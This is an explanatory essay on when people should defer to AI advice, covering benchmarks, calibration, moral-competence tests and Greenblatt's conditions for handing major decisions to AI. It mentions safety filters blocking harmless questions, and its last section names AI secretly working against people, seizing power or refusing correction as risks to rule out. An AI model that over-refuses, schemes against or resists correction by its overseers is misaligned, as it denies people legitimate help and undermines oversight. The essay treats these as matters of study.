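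Another objection is that replacing one's own reasoning can trap people who trust the wrong authorities. Lackey points out that someone raised among extremists may sincerely judge that the group's leaders are the most reliable guides to the truth. Jäger replies that those leaders aren't authorities, because they aren't better placed to know, but admits that this doesn't help people who pick the wrong leaders. Lange thinks AI could make the trap harder to notice, since algorithms can also influence which evidence people see.

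Replacing people's reasoning with AI advice can also leave them with a belief they don't understand. Jäger notes that teachers usually want pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong, not swap it for the teacher's conclusion. A doctor who adopts an opaque system's diagnosis gives up her own reasoning, and Lange points out that she may get no other reasoning to replace it.

This last objection applies best to systems that output only a score. Language models offer reasons, although these may not reflect how the model reached its answer. How much the loss of understanding matters also depends on what the person wants. A patient with pneumonia mostly needs the right drug, while a medical student who copies the answer doesn't learn what the exercise was meant to teach. Lange (2026) argues in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare* that replacing a person's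 reasoning is especially harmful in psychotherapy, because therapy is supposed to develop the patient's own self-knowledge and critical reflection.

### Deference with exceptions

Lange proposes that an AI's output should contribute to a person's reasons without replacing them. In practice, the person should defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but withhold or reconsider that deference under any of four conditions:

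- *Domain mismatch*: the question is outside the area where the system has proved reliable.
- *Evidence of unreliability*: the system seems biased or keeps making the same errors.
- *Conflicting authority*: a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- *Novel evidence*: the person has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

It is unclear how much this differs from replacement with exceptions. When none of the conditions applies, the person defers, and their own reasons have no effect on the answer. Defenders of replacement allow exceptions too. Zagzebski doesn't expect you to obey a doctor who tells you to take 4,000 pills a day, even if the doctor's advice has always been sound. Grundmann lets laypeople reject an authority's claim if other authorities disagree, if it involves a logical mistake, or if it implies something false in another field.

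The two views differ most clearly when a person has relevant evidence that the AI hasn't seen. On a strict reading of replacement, a patient with such evidence should set it aside once the AI has given its view, whereas Lange would have them use it. They could weigh it themselves or give it to the AI and ask again. Asking again is often better, because the patient may know that they take a certain drug without knowing how much it matters. They should state the fact and leave out their own conclusion, because in the trial by Everett and colleagues the AI's opinion shifted towards the clinician's when it had seen the clinician's opinion.

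Lange's rule is close to replacement, with generous exceptions. This is arguably an advantage, because the radiologists and physicians in earlier sections weighed AI advice freely and did it badly, and a short list of reasons to stop and think may be easier to follow. But people still have to think about each case to notice when an exception applies, so they save less effort than under full replacement. Lange hopes this will also preserve experts' skills. That seems optimistic if the exceptions are rare, because a doctor who defers in 95 cases out of 100 gets little practice.

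Ordinary users would find some of the conditions hard to apply. A scanner that detects one disease has a fairly clear domain, but a chatbot answers questions about almost anything, and few users know which uses researchers have tested. One user also sees too few cases to detect a systematic error. Users can more easily tell when they have evidence the AI lacks, at least with a chatbot, because they can look at what they typed and see what they left out.

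Disagreement between authorities is hard to interpret. With the accuracies in the worked example, the AI has a 69% chance of being right when one doctor disagrees with it, but only a 36% chance when two such doctors independently disagree with it. If both doctors learned the same mistake from the same textbook, though, the second doctor's opinion adds little evidence. A patient who has to decide today can't wait for someone to work out how much the disagreement means.

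Lange concedes that few current systems meet the requirements for default deference, which include sustained accuracy, ongoing checks and a way for users to notice when an exception applies. Some narrow medical imaging systems come close. For the rest, the version in Lange's 2026 article may be more useful, because it weights the AI's output by its demonstrated reliability. It is unclear whether people can keep that weight steady, because they tend to see a chatbot as more human the longer they talk to it.

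### Can a system without beliefs be an authority?

Some philosophers would object that none of this applies to AI, because only something with beliefs can be an authority. Goldman, for example, defines experts partly by their true beliefs. In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce separates this requirement from the other part of Goldman's 2018 account, that experts help others solve problems they couldn't solve alone. An AI without beliefs could give this help and still not count as an expert under Goldman's definition.

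The philosopher Rico Hauswald drops the belief requirement. According to Bell's summary in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), Hauswald counts anything as an authority if it indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that a person should accept the claim. Bell objects that this makes a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. We should believe what the rings indicate, but if that is enough to make them an authority, the word just means "reliable".

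Bell suggests leaving the definitions alone and treating an AI *as if* it were a person giving testimony, then asking whether conclusions about people carry over. A conclusion carries over if the AI shares the features that the conclusion depends on and no known difference undermines it. People should prefer experts with good track records because a good record suggests that a source is likely to be right, and this is equally true of an AI. But someone who trusts a doctor because she would be ashamed to mislead a patient can't apply that reason to an AI that feels no shame. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) similarly applies accounts of trustworthy testimony to language models without attributing beliefs or intentions to them.

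Others disagree about how far AI systems are comparable to human experts. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate they are. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) respond to a similar criticism by arguing that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert.

The track-record argument uses only error rates, so it doesn't depend on whether an AI has beliefs and intentions. These matter more for Keren's argument for replacement, which is based on trust. He thinks that when someone tells you something, they invite you to take their word for it, and that accepting means lowering your guard and no longer relying on your own reasons. Jäger replies that you can lower your guard partway. If an AI has no intentions, it can't give its word, so Keren's argument gives no reason to let its output replace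 your own reasoning.

### What a novice can find out

All of these views require people to recognise which sources are reliable. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a *novice*, who can't judge the subject directly, could use to choose between two experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of bias, and track records. Bell thinks much of this also applies to choosing between two AIs.

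Arguments are less useful for judging AI than for judging people. If one expert rebuts every point and the other has no answer, Goldman thinks a novice has some reason to favour the first, even without following the details. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign of expertise, because coached witnesses can give them too. They are almost no evidence of it in a language model, which can produce a fluent reply to nearly any objection. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that comparing arguments works even for people, because a well-prepared debater will usually outshine an expert who isn't skilled at debating. A novice can still check the parts of an answer that take no expertise, such as whether a court case exists.

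Agreement between several chatbots is also weak evidence that they are right unless they are at least partly independent. Levy argues that novices can't judge independence even among human experts, since good scientists rely heavily on each other and only an insider can tell when that reliance is excessive.

*Appraisals* are more promising, because a novice can look up whether a regulator has approved a system or outside researchers have tested it. Goldman thinks a novice can extend trust from proven experts to the people they train. Extending trust from one version of an AI to the next is less safe, because an update may make the system worse at some tasks. The novice therefore needs results for the version they are using.

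A novice can partly detect *bias*. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can usually find out which company built an AI and who paid to test it, but not what is missing from its training data. They can also check whether a chatbot is just agreeing with them by asking the same question in two separate conversations and hinting at opposite answers. If its answers follow the hints, they should give them little weight.

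Goldman rates a *track record* most highly, and checking one takes no expertise when the result is plain to see, as when a broken air conditioner starts working again. There are so many ways to get a repair wrong that repeated success is unlikely to be luck. The same is true of an AI's advice, but a short record proves little. An AI that is right 90% of the time will get five answers in a row right 59% of the time, and one that is right 70% of the time will do so 17% of the time. Five successful repairs are also no evidence of how well the AI interprets a blood test.

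For most serious questions, a novice therefore has to rely on records that other people have compiled. Levy argues that criteria like Goldman's only help people extend trust they have already placed well. A patient who believes whatever a company says about its own product will find its published accuracy figures reassuring whether or not they are sound. A working air conditioner is better evidence because its owner can see that it works without trusting anyone. But few patients can check a diagnosis that way before they have to act on it, so they depend on someone else having tested the AI properly.

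## How can a test tell competence from a good copy?

Someone who relies on other people's tests of an AI wants to know about its competence, meaning its capacity to do the task under suitable conditions, but the tests measure its performance. A student who has stolen the answers can pass without knowing the subject, and one who knows it well may panic and fail. A language model can likewise pass because its training text contained the answers or because a surface cue in the questions gives them away. A competent model can also fail because of how the researchers ran the test.

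*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that researchers often warn against inferring competence from a model's success but rarely against inferring incompetence from its failure. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this imbalance comes from a reasonable wish to stop people from seeing human qualities in machines without evidence. But it leaves researchers open to two biases that can lead them to overlook a model's competence.

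### Outside obstacles and unfamiliar methods

Millière and Rathkopf call one of these biases *auxiliary oversight*, the assumption that a failed test always shows a lack of competence. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a competent system fail.

*Task demands* are what a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model has learned that "the keys to the cabinet" should be followed by "are" and not "is". They can compare the probabilities the model gives to the two words, or they can ask it which word is likely to come next. Asking adds a second task, because the model must report on the sentence as well as continue it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models from the GPT-3 era and found that reading the probabilities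 generally gave results as good as asking, or better. A wrong answer to the question therefore does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

*Limited computation* can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as researchers allow. Researchers gave it a passage about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big after a few repetitions, but favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

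The remaining obstacle is interference between mechanisms. Researchers have trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. A network can develop a general method for these sums and still get new ones wrong for a while, because answers it memorised earlier in training interfere with the method.

These obstacles matter for trust if the user can't remove them. A doctor sees a model's answer but not its internal probabilities, so knowledge missing from the answer doesn't help her. But if the model failed only because the hospital had chosen its fastest setting, the hospital could change the setting.

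The other bias is *mechanistic chauvinism*, dismissing a model's competence because it works differently from ours. A system that looks up sums in a giant table can't add, because it fails on any sum outside the table, but a system with a general method for addition can, even if no person would do it that way. Millière and Rathkopf think a method should be judged by how general and flexible it is. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, since we know those best, but they treat them as a guide to what to look for, not as a requirement.

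This is a good reason not to reject a strange method, but it also makes human exams less informative about machines. A medical licensing exam tests only a sample of what a doctor needs. We trust it partly because we know which abilities tend to go together in people. Someone who can interpret a difficult blood test can almost certainly count the tubes, but a model that can interpret the test may not be able to count them.

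Millière and Rathkopf relate mechanistic chauvinism to what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls *anthropofabulation*, which means defining mental abilities in human terms and exaggerating how well humans perform. Researchers who do this compare a machine with an idealised person who never gets distracted or guesses, and real people fall short of that standard. In an experiment reported in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people who had got everyday reasoning questions wrong answered the same questions again later, and their two answers were only moderately consistent. Some of their mistakes were apparently slips, so a fair test should allow for slips by machines as well.

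### The dispute over letter strings

Told that *abcd* becomes *abce*, most people say that *ijkl* should become *ijkm*, replacing the last letter with the one after it. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 puzzles like this and other kinds of analogy. GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve analogy problems without being trained on them.

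The ordinary alphabet appears so often in training text that GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences. Damian Hodel and Jevin West therefore tried a made-up alphabet in *Response* (2023). In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved 2 to 20 letters or replaced letters with symbols, and showed the altered alphabet in each problem. For example, if *e* and *m* trade places, the letter after *l* is *e*, so a problem that replaces the last letter with the next one should turn *ijkl* into *ijke*.

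On the simplest puzzles, people were right 75% of the time across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the normal one, but the models did much worse with the strange ones. On the hardest puzzles, which combined several complications, people got 26% right and GPT-4 about 20%.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the altered alphabets tested counting. They argued that solving such a puzzle requires working out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models count badly. They tried a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to find the letters' positions, and it solved 70 of 120 puzzles, about as well as people. GPT-4 without code did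 significantly worse. The version with code did equally well on a second shuffled alphabet that the team had just invented, so it was probably not remembering published answers.

Lewis and Mitchell object that nobody needs to know that *p* is the 21st letter of a list to see which letter comes after it. They had also checked that the models understood the altered alphabets. GPT-4 always gave the next letter correctly, and it gave the previous one correctly 97% of the time even where letters had moved. Millière and Rathkopf are more sympathetic to the counting explanation. They point out that people also have to keep track of their place, but can easily look back at the alphabet.

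The comprehension checks show that GPT-4 could do the individual steps, but not whether it failed to see the analogy or saw it and lost its place. The experiment with code doesn't settle this either, because GPT-4 could also write out its reasoning when it had code, but had to give only an answer when it didn't. Writing out the reasoning may have helped by itself. There is some evidence that the code mattered, though. In one type of puzzle, the model had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. Out of ten of these puzzles, it solved only the one in which it used code to measure the gap.

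So the reply from Webb's team shows that a model that fails with a strange alphabet may still be able to reason by analogy. Lewis and Mitchell's results show that GPT-3's success with the normal alphabet was a poor guide to how it would do with others. Another of their tests supports this and is harder to explain by trouble with counting. In number puzzles with one missing entry, they moved the gap from its usual place in the bottom right corner. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. When asked where the gap was, GPT-4 located it correctly in all nine positions.

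The results have changed with newer models. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them the shuffled-alphabet puzzles from Webb's team. GPT-5.4 got 99% right when the puzzles used neighbouring letters and 97% when they skipped letters. GLM-5.3 got 59% and 30%. People had scored 51.5% on the puzzles that skipped letters. So it would be wrong to say that language models in general can or can't solve these puzzles. But the puzzles had been online since 2024 and the researchers used only one alphabet, so GPT-5.4's score is weaker evidence of competence than the same score on a new alphabet would be.

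### Giving people and machines the same test

In "the keys that the guard near the gates holds are old", "are" has to agree with "keys", although other nouns come between them. Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences with nested clauses like this, and people did better. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He retested models with a few worked examples in the prompt, to match the help people had received. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

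The examples may have taught the models the task instead of revealing what they already knew, but the people's training may have done the same, so the comparison is at least fairer than the original one. Lampinen's result shows what the model can do with a little help. The original result is still useful because it shows what users would get if they asked a question without giving any examples, as many will.

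### What each check can and can't show

Researchers can make a test more informative in several ways. Each reduces one of the two errors, but most can also cause errors.

| Check | Error it guards against | Error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen problems | Overattribution, if the model memorised answers | Underattribution, if the new problems are harder than those in real use |
| Changed wording | Overattribution, if the model relied on surface cues | Underattribution, if the change adds an extra task such as counting |
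| Repeated trials | Overattribution, if one answer was lucky | Overattribution, if people mistake consistency for accuracy |
| Matched human baselines | Underattribution, if people had more help or the standard is an ideal person | Overattribution, if the people tested were careless or unqualified |
| Extra time or tools | Underattribution, if the model lacked room to work | Overattribution, if ordinary users won't have the same time or tools |
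| Confidence against accuracy | Overattribution on doubtful cases and underattribution on clear ones | Overattribution, if the confidence figures don't hold for new kinds of case |
| Inspecting mechanisms | Overattribution from shortcuts and underattribution from interference | Either error, if researchers misread what they find |

*Unseen problems* address contamination, which happens when test questions or close copies of them appear in training data. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping some questions secret and building in tests for leaks. It notes that models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, probably because of contamination. Even if no answers leak, developers can contaminate a benchmark by repeatedly choosing training methods that raise its score.

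Changing how a question is presented can expose a model that depends on its form. Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. It was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first but on only 13 when it came second, while people were right 78% of the time in either order. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports a broader test of 15 models on 2,365 easy questions, each asked in 32 ways that varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of examples. The researchers calculated how well one way of asking shows which questions are hard for a model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. No model scored above 0.65, and some accurate models were unstable. A single run of a test can therefore give a reasonable average without showing which questions the model is likely to get wrong.

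Extra reasoning time helps with some tasks much more than others. When researchers raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, the share of mathematical and symbolic tasks it solved consistently rose from 55% to 98%. For tasks that involved interpreting images, the share rose only from 67% to 70%. A low score at low effort is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do math, but stronger evidence that it can't interpret images.

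Inspecting a model's mechanisms is the most direct way to find out whether it has a general method or a table of memorised answers. But Millière and Rathkopf warn that a pattern inside a network can look meaningful and contribute little to what the network does. Researchers can partly guard against this by altering the pattern and seeing whether the output changes. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) argues that such interventions, combined with careful control of a model's training data, could also help test theories of human language. But finding a sound method for one task doesn't show that the model will use it in every case.

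### Right once or right every time

Repeated trials matter because people rely on a system many times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four versions that differed only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

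The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers used the six tries to estimate how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only about 61% of the time. The true figure is higher because failures cluster on particular questions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on one try and got four tries in a row right 97.5% of the time. When it got a question wrong, it usually got it wrong every time. Someone who checked its answer by asking again would nearly always get the same answer, right or wrong.

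Changing the question slightly is a better check. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four versions of a question, it usually failed on only one. Asking a different model may not help as much, because models often fail on the same version. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the 86% doesn't estimate how these models do on everyday questions. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent. People were right 90.8% of the time on one version of each question, but the researchers didn't test them on repeated tries or on the other versions. If people's slips were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Their slips probably aren't independent, but perhaps few people would meet a standard of 16 correct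 answers in a row.

Models and people also had trouble with different questions. People struggled most with logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. People naturally assume that someone who can do a hard task can do an easier one, so a user who judges difficulty by their own experience will check a model's answers in the wrong places.

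A model can also be perfectly consistent and wrong. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared how people and models answered differently worded questions about the same values issue. People gave matching answers about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time. This extra consistency made the models less accurate at representing human opinion, which they were supposed to do.

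### Does a benchmark measure what its name says?

Even a test with no leaks and stable results may measure the wrong thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that a reliable benchmark is useful only if it gives a good estimate of the capability people care about. Psychologists call this *construct validity*, and they have to worry about it because nobody can observe something like intelligence directly.

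Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, 32% compared models with people, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Such estimates matter because a model that gets 90% on a 200-question test could easily have a true accuracy anywhere from 85% to 93% on questions of that kind.

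The choice of questions can also mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics problems from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the validity of 56 benchmarks by comparing how they ranked 53 models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, but often they didn't. The scoring method also mattered, and in one analysis benchmarks' rankings were better predicted by whether they shared a scoring method than by whether they were supposed to measure the same ability.

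In one question from a benchmark for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on this benchmark were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

These correlations don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability in language models. Large, well-trained models tend to be better at everything, which would make the rankings similar even if the abilities were distinct, and Desai and colleagues didn't control for this. Still, a hospital that picks a model for its high "reasoning" score may just be picking one that is good in general. The hospital would learn more by testing models on its own cases.

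### From an average to a particular case

Suppose a hospital does this and finds that a model is right 90% of the time. Like any track record, that figure is the chance of being right about a patient picked at random, but the next patient might be a child or have a rare condition that makes the usual test results misleading.

Confidence figures can help if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the answers are right, but calibration isn't enough. Two models might each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right. The first assigns 90% confidence to every answer. The second assigns 99% confidence to 800 answers, of which 792 are right, and 54% to the other 200, of which 108 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's figures help a doctor decide which answers to check.

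If the doctor wants to be at least 95% sure before acting, she can't act on any of the first model's answers without checking. She can act on 800 of the second model's answers, about 8 of which will be wrong, and check the remaining 200. With the second model, she avoids most of the over-reliance that would come from accepting every answer and most of the under-reliance that would come from accepting none.

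Calibration is an average, so a model can be calibrated overall but not for some groups of patients. Suppose a model is 90% confident about each patient in a set, and four-fifths of them are adults. If it is right for 95% of the adults and 70% of the children, it is right 90% of the time overall and looks calibrated. A doctor who treats children and relies on the model's stated confidence would trust it far too much. The hospital can detect this by checking calibration separately for children, if its records include enough of them.

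A model could also *abstain*, declining to answer when its confidence is low. If the second model declined those 200 questions, it would be right on 99% of the rest. An accuracy figure like this should always come with the share of questions answered, because a model can score highly by answering only the easiest ones. Abstaining also loses some correct answers, since the model would have got 108 of those 200 right.

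Expressions of doubt in an answer could also warn users that it may be wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models hedged on 39% of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. But Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show whether hedging is a useful warning. Models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of wrong responses.

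Safety filters blocked some of the Anthropic models' responses to these harmless questions, and a blocked response doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. Kelly and colleagues counted these as failures, which makes sense if the user needs an answer. But for a doctor who can ask a colleague instead, a refusal is usually much less harmful than a confident mistake. To test whether a model declines the right questions, researchers should also make it answer the ones it declined and see how many it gets right.

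## What standard applies where answers cannot be checked?

A hospital can measure a model's accuracy only because it eventually learns which diagnoses were right. There is no agreed right answer to whether a daughter should move her reluctant father into a care home, or whether a laboratory should commit its next two years to one idea. The daughter may never find out whether she chose well, and the laboratory will see how its own idea turned out but not what the alternative would have produced.

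Without an answer key, researchers often measure how closely a model's answers match people's. This can rank a worse adviser above a better one. Suppose moral questions have right answers, and the AI and the person from the earlier example answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI gets 90 right and the person 80, with independent errors, so they agree on 74. A perfect copy of the person would get only 80 right but agree with the person on all 100, so it would score higher than the AI. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would also reproduce their mistakes.

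### The facsimile problem

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, Nature, February 2026) describes the *facsimile problem*, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. The paper distinguishes moral performance, or giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, or giving those answers based on morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026).

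The distinction between competence and performance matters even to someone who cares only about results. A model might condemn every lie in a test because the word "lie" usually appears alongside disapproval. It would score well until it was asked about a harmless lie, such as one told to hide a surprise party from a spouse. Haas and colleagues think evidence of competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

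They propose adversarial tests to expose imitation and confirmatory tests to provide positive evidence of competence. The adversarial questions have to be new, because models have already been trained on the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them. One proposed case involves artificial insemination and a man who becomes a half-brother within his own family. A model relying on surface resemblance might treat the case as incest.

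The researchers also want to vary the details of each question. A competent model would change its answer when a relevant detail changes, such as whether a lie is part of a surprise party, but not when an irrelevant one does, such as whether someone tells the lie on a Monday or a Tuesday.

Models have often failed the second half of this test. Oh and Demberg's *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". When Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, models' ratings matched people's significantly less closely, though the drop varied by model. So a close match on well-known scenarios may partly reflect what a model has read about them.

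Reasonable moral views differ between cultures and areas of life, and new test questions can't solve this problem of *moral pluralism*. Haas and colleagues suggest that tests may need to be specific to a culture, but that leaves open whose views within the culture should count.

### What tests of moral competence have measured

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar survey 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. They report that 52 compared models' answers with a reference standard, such as the views of crowd workers or experts. Only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, and three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. None checked whether the justification a model gave was the basis for its verdict.

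Snoswell and colleagues think that most moral questions above a certain level of complexity have no reference answer, and that taking a vote doesn't create one. Suppose three people agree that Tom owes an apology if and only if what he said was a lie and did harm. Ann thinks it was a lie and did harm. Ben thinks it was a lie but did no harm, and Cal thinks it did harm but wasn't a lie. Most of them believe that Tom lied, most believe that what he said did harm, and most believe that he owes no apology, so a model that matched the majority on every question would contradict itself.

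When answers cannot be checked, one proposal is to ask whether a model is *reasonable*, as people in a diverse society ask about each other. A reasonable adviser gives answers within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This standard can rule out bad advisers without settling every moral dispute. But people still have to decide what range is acceptable, and a society can be wrong about that.

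Kilov and colleagues also object that nearly all the tests show the model what matters. In an earlier version of their paper, they describe how test writers leave out background clutter, use loaded verbs such as "steal", and end with a question that makes clear there is a dilemma. Someone with a real problem may not know which facts are important, or even that there is a moral problem.

Kilov and colleagues tested how much this help matters by comparing six models with members of the public on two sets of 12 cases. One set came from published research. The other was new, and its cases buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Almost 600 people judged each set of answers, choosing the better of two without being told who had written them. The table shows how many of the six models did significantly better or worse than the public.

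| Skill | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting what matters morally | 4 better | 3 worse |
| Weighing how much it matters | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Giving reasons | 1 better | No clear difference |
| Reaching a conclusion | 1 better | No clear difference |
| Noticing missing information | 4 better | 1 better |

The gaps were modest. On the new cases, even the model that was worst at spotting what mattered would still have beaten the human answer about 41% of the time. The comparison also favoured people, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. Since the new cases were both unfamiliar and cluttered, the experiment can't show which caused the gaps.

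These were models from 2024 and early 2025. Lazar, a co-author of that study, describes a larger one in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* His team gave newer models 1,000 cases, with and without distractions such as irrelevant detail or a surrounding chat. The models picked out mostly the same features either way. This is good evidence that distractions no longer mislead them, but weaker evidence that they pick out the right features, because a model that missed the same feature both times would also look stable. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy to distinguish between good models.

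### Would people pass?

The benchmark MoReBench replaces the single right answer with a list of things that good reasoning should include. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, and a language model judges whether a response meets it. The researchers concluded that moral reasoning was lacking in leading models.

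Zhu and Lazar (2026) dispute this in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* The experts had written lists of criteria, while the models had written essays, so Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists too. On 100 scenarios, the lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the experts' points, while the same models' essays covered 68% to 72%. A good essay doesn't mention every relevant point, so an omission doesn't prove that the model missed it.

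But lists from four much smaller models covered 81% to 86%, although their essays scored only 53% to 58%. If a small model does almost as well as a leading one, the exercise may mostly reward naming many considerations. A person asking for advice also needs to know which ones matter most.

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' lists broke the benchmark's own rule about how general a criterion should be. Rewriting those lists raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. Because scores can change this much when the lists are rewritten, a score of 70% alone is weak evidence of whether a model reasons well.

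Lazar objects that nobody knows how people would score on the benchmark. Its own checks give a rough idea. Chiu and colleagues had experts write essays of about 500 words on 30 scenarios, and the essays meant to be high quality averaged 0.53 and 0.55 in two groups. If these figures are on the same scale as the models' scores, good essays by philosophers scored lower than leading models did. But short essays have less room to meet criteria, and the scenarios weren't the same. In Kilov's experiment, professional philosophers did no better than the public on any of the skills.

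Lazar thinks models should meet a higher standard of coherence than people do. His team tested coherence with "ladders" of seven statements, each clearly better than the last, as saving two lives is better than saving one. The team compared each statement with unrelated ones. A coherent model should choose a statement more often the higher it is on the ladder. The best models passed 70% to 80% of the time, while a base model, trained only to predict text, passed 10% of the time.

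People would probably break some of these patterns too. Lazar holds models to a higher standard because laws, institutions and other people's reactions keep human inconsistency in check. This is a fair reason for caution about an AI that acts alone. It is a weaker reason to reject an AI adviser, because the user is still subject to all those checks. It is more useful to compare the adviser with whoever the user would otherwise have asked.

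### Is it wrong to defer on moral questions?

Even if a model gave better moral advice than most people, someone could still object to acting on it without understanding why it was right. If a woman reports a friend's fraud only because a chatbot recommended it, her lack of understanding seems to be a problem in a way that a patient's ignorance of how a prescribed pill works is not.

One thing she has missed is being able to justify herself to her friend. Snoswell and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, argue that people who disagree show each other respect by justifying themselves. If she says only "The AI told me to," her friend has nothing to respond to. She may also not know what to do next time, if the facts differ a little and she has nobody to ask.

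These harms are real, but they fall mainly on her and her relationships, while a moral mistake often harms someone else. If a hospital wrongly withdraws a patient's treatment, the patient is no better off because the doctors reasoned it out for themselves. The threshold rule can include both kinds of harm. If the two errors are equally bad and deferring does extra harm a fifth as large as an error, the threshold for following the AI rises from 50% to 60%. The objection therefore makes moral deference harder to justify but doesn't rule it out.

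The more serious obstacle is that nobody can measure how often the AI is right in such disagreements. People's reactions to its advice are a poor substitute, because they can partly reflect attitudes to AI. In *A moral Turing test*, participants were less likely to agree with a judgment if they believed an AI had written it, regardless of who actually had. Yet they favoured the AI-written justifications in particularly hard moral cases.

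People can avoid some of this uncertainty by asking an AI for considerations before asking for a verdict. If the AI points out that the daughter's brother would have to do most of the nursing at home, she can judge for herself whether that is true and whether it matters. She is then persuaded by a reason instead of deferring to the AI. A slanted list could still mislead her, so it helps to ask for the best case on each side.

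### Handing over major decisions

Research and strategy can be as hard to check as moral advice, because people may not learn for years whether a plan was sound. Even so, some people expect AI to take over very large decisions of this kind. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers what would have to be true before people let AI do nearly all the work of building its successors, managing serious risks and deciding strategy. This goes well beyond taking advice, because people could no longer check most of what the AI did.

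Greenblatt's conditions are roughly these:

- *Good faith*: the AI isn't secretly working against people, doesn't try to seize power, and continues to accept correction from the people in charge.
- *Judgment without feedback*: it reasons well even about questions where nobody will soon learn the answer.
- *Competence on uncheckable work*: it applies its full ability to messy, conceptual problems, including ones unlike anything people could check in training.

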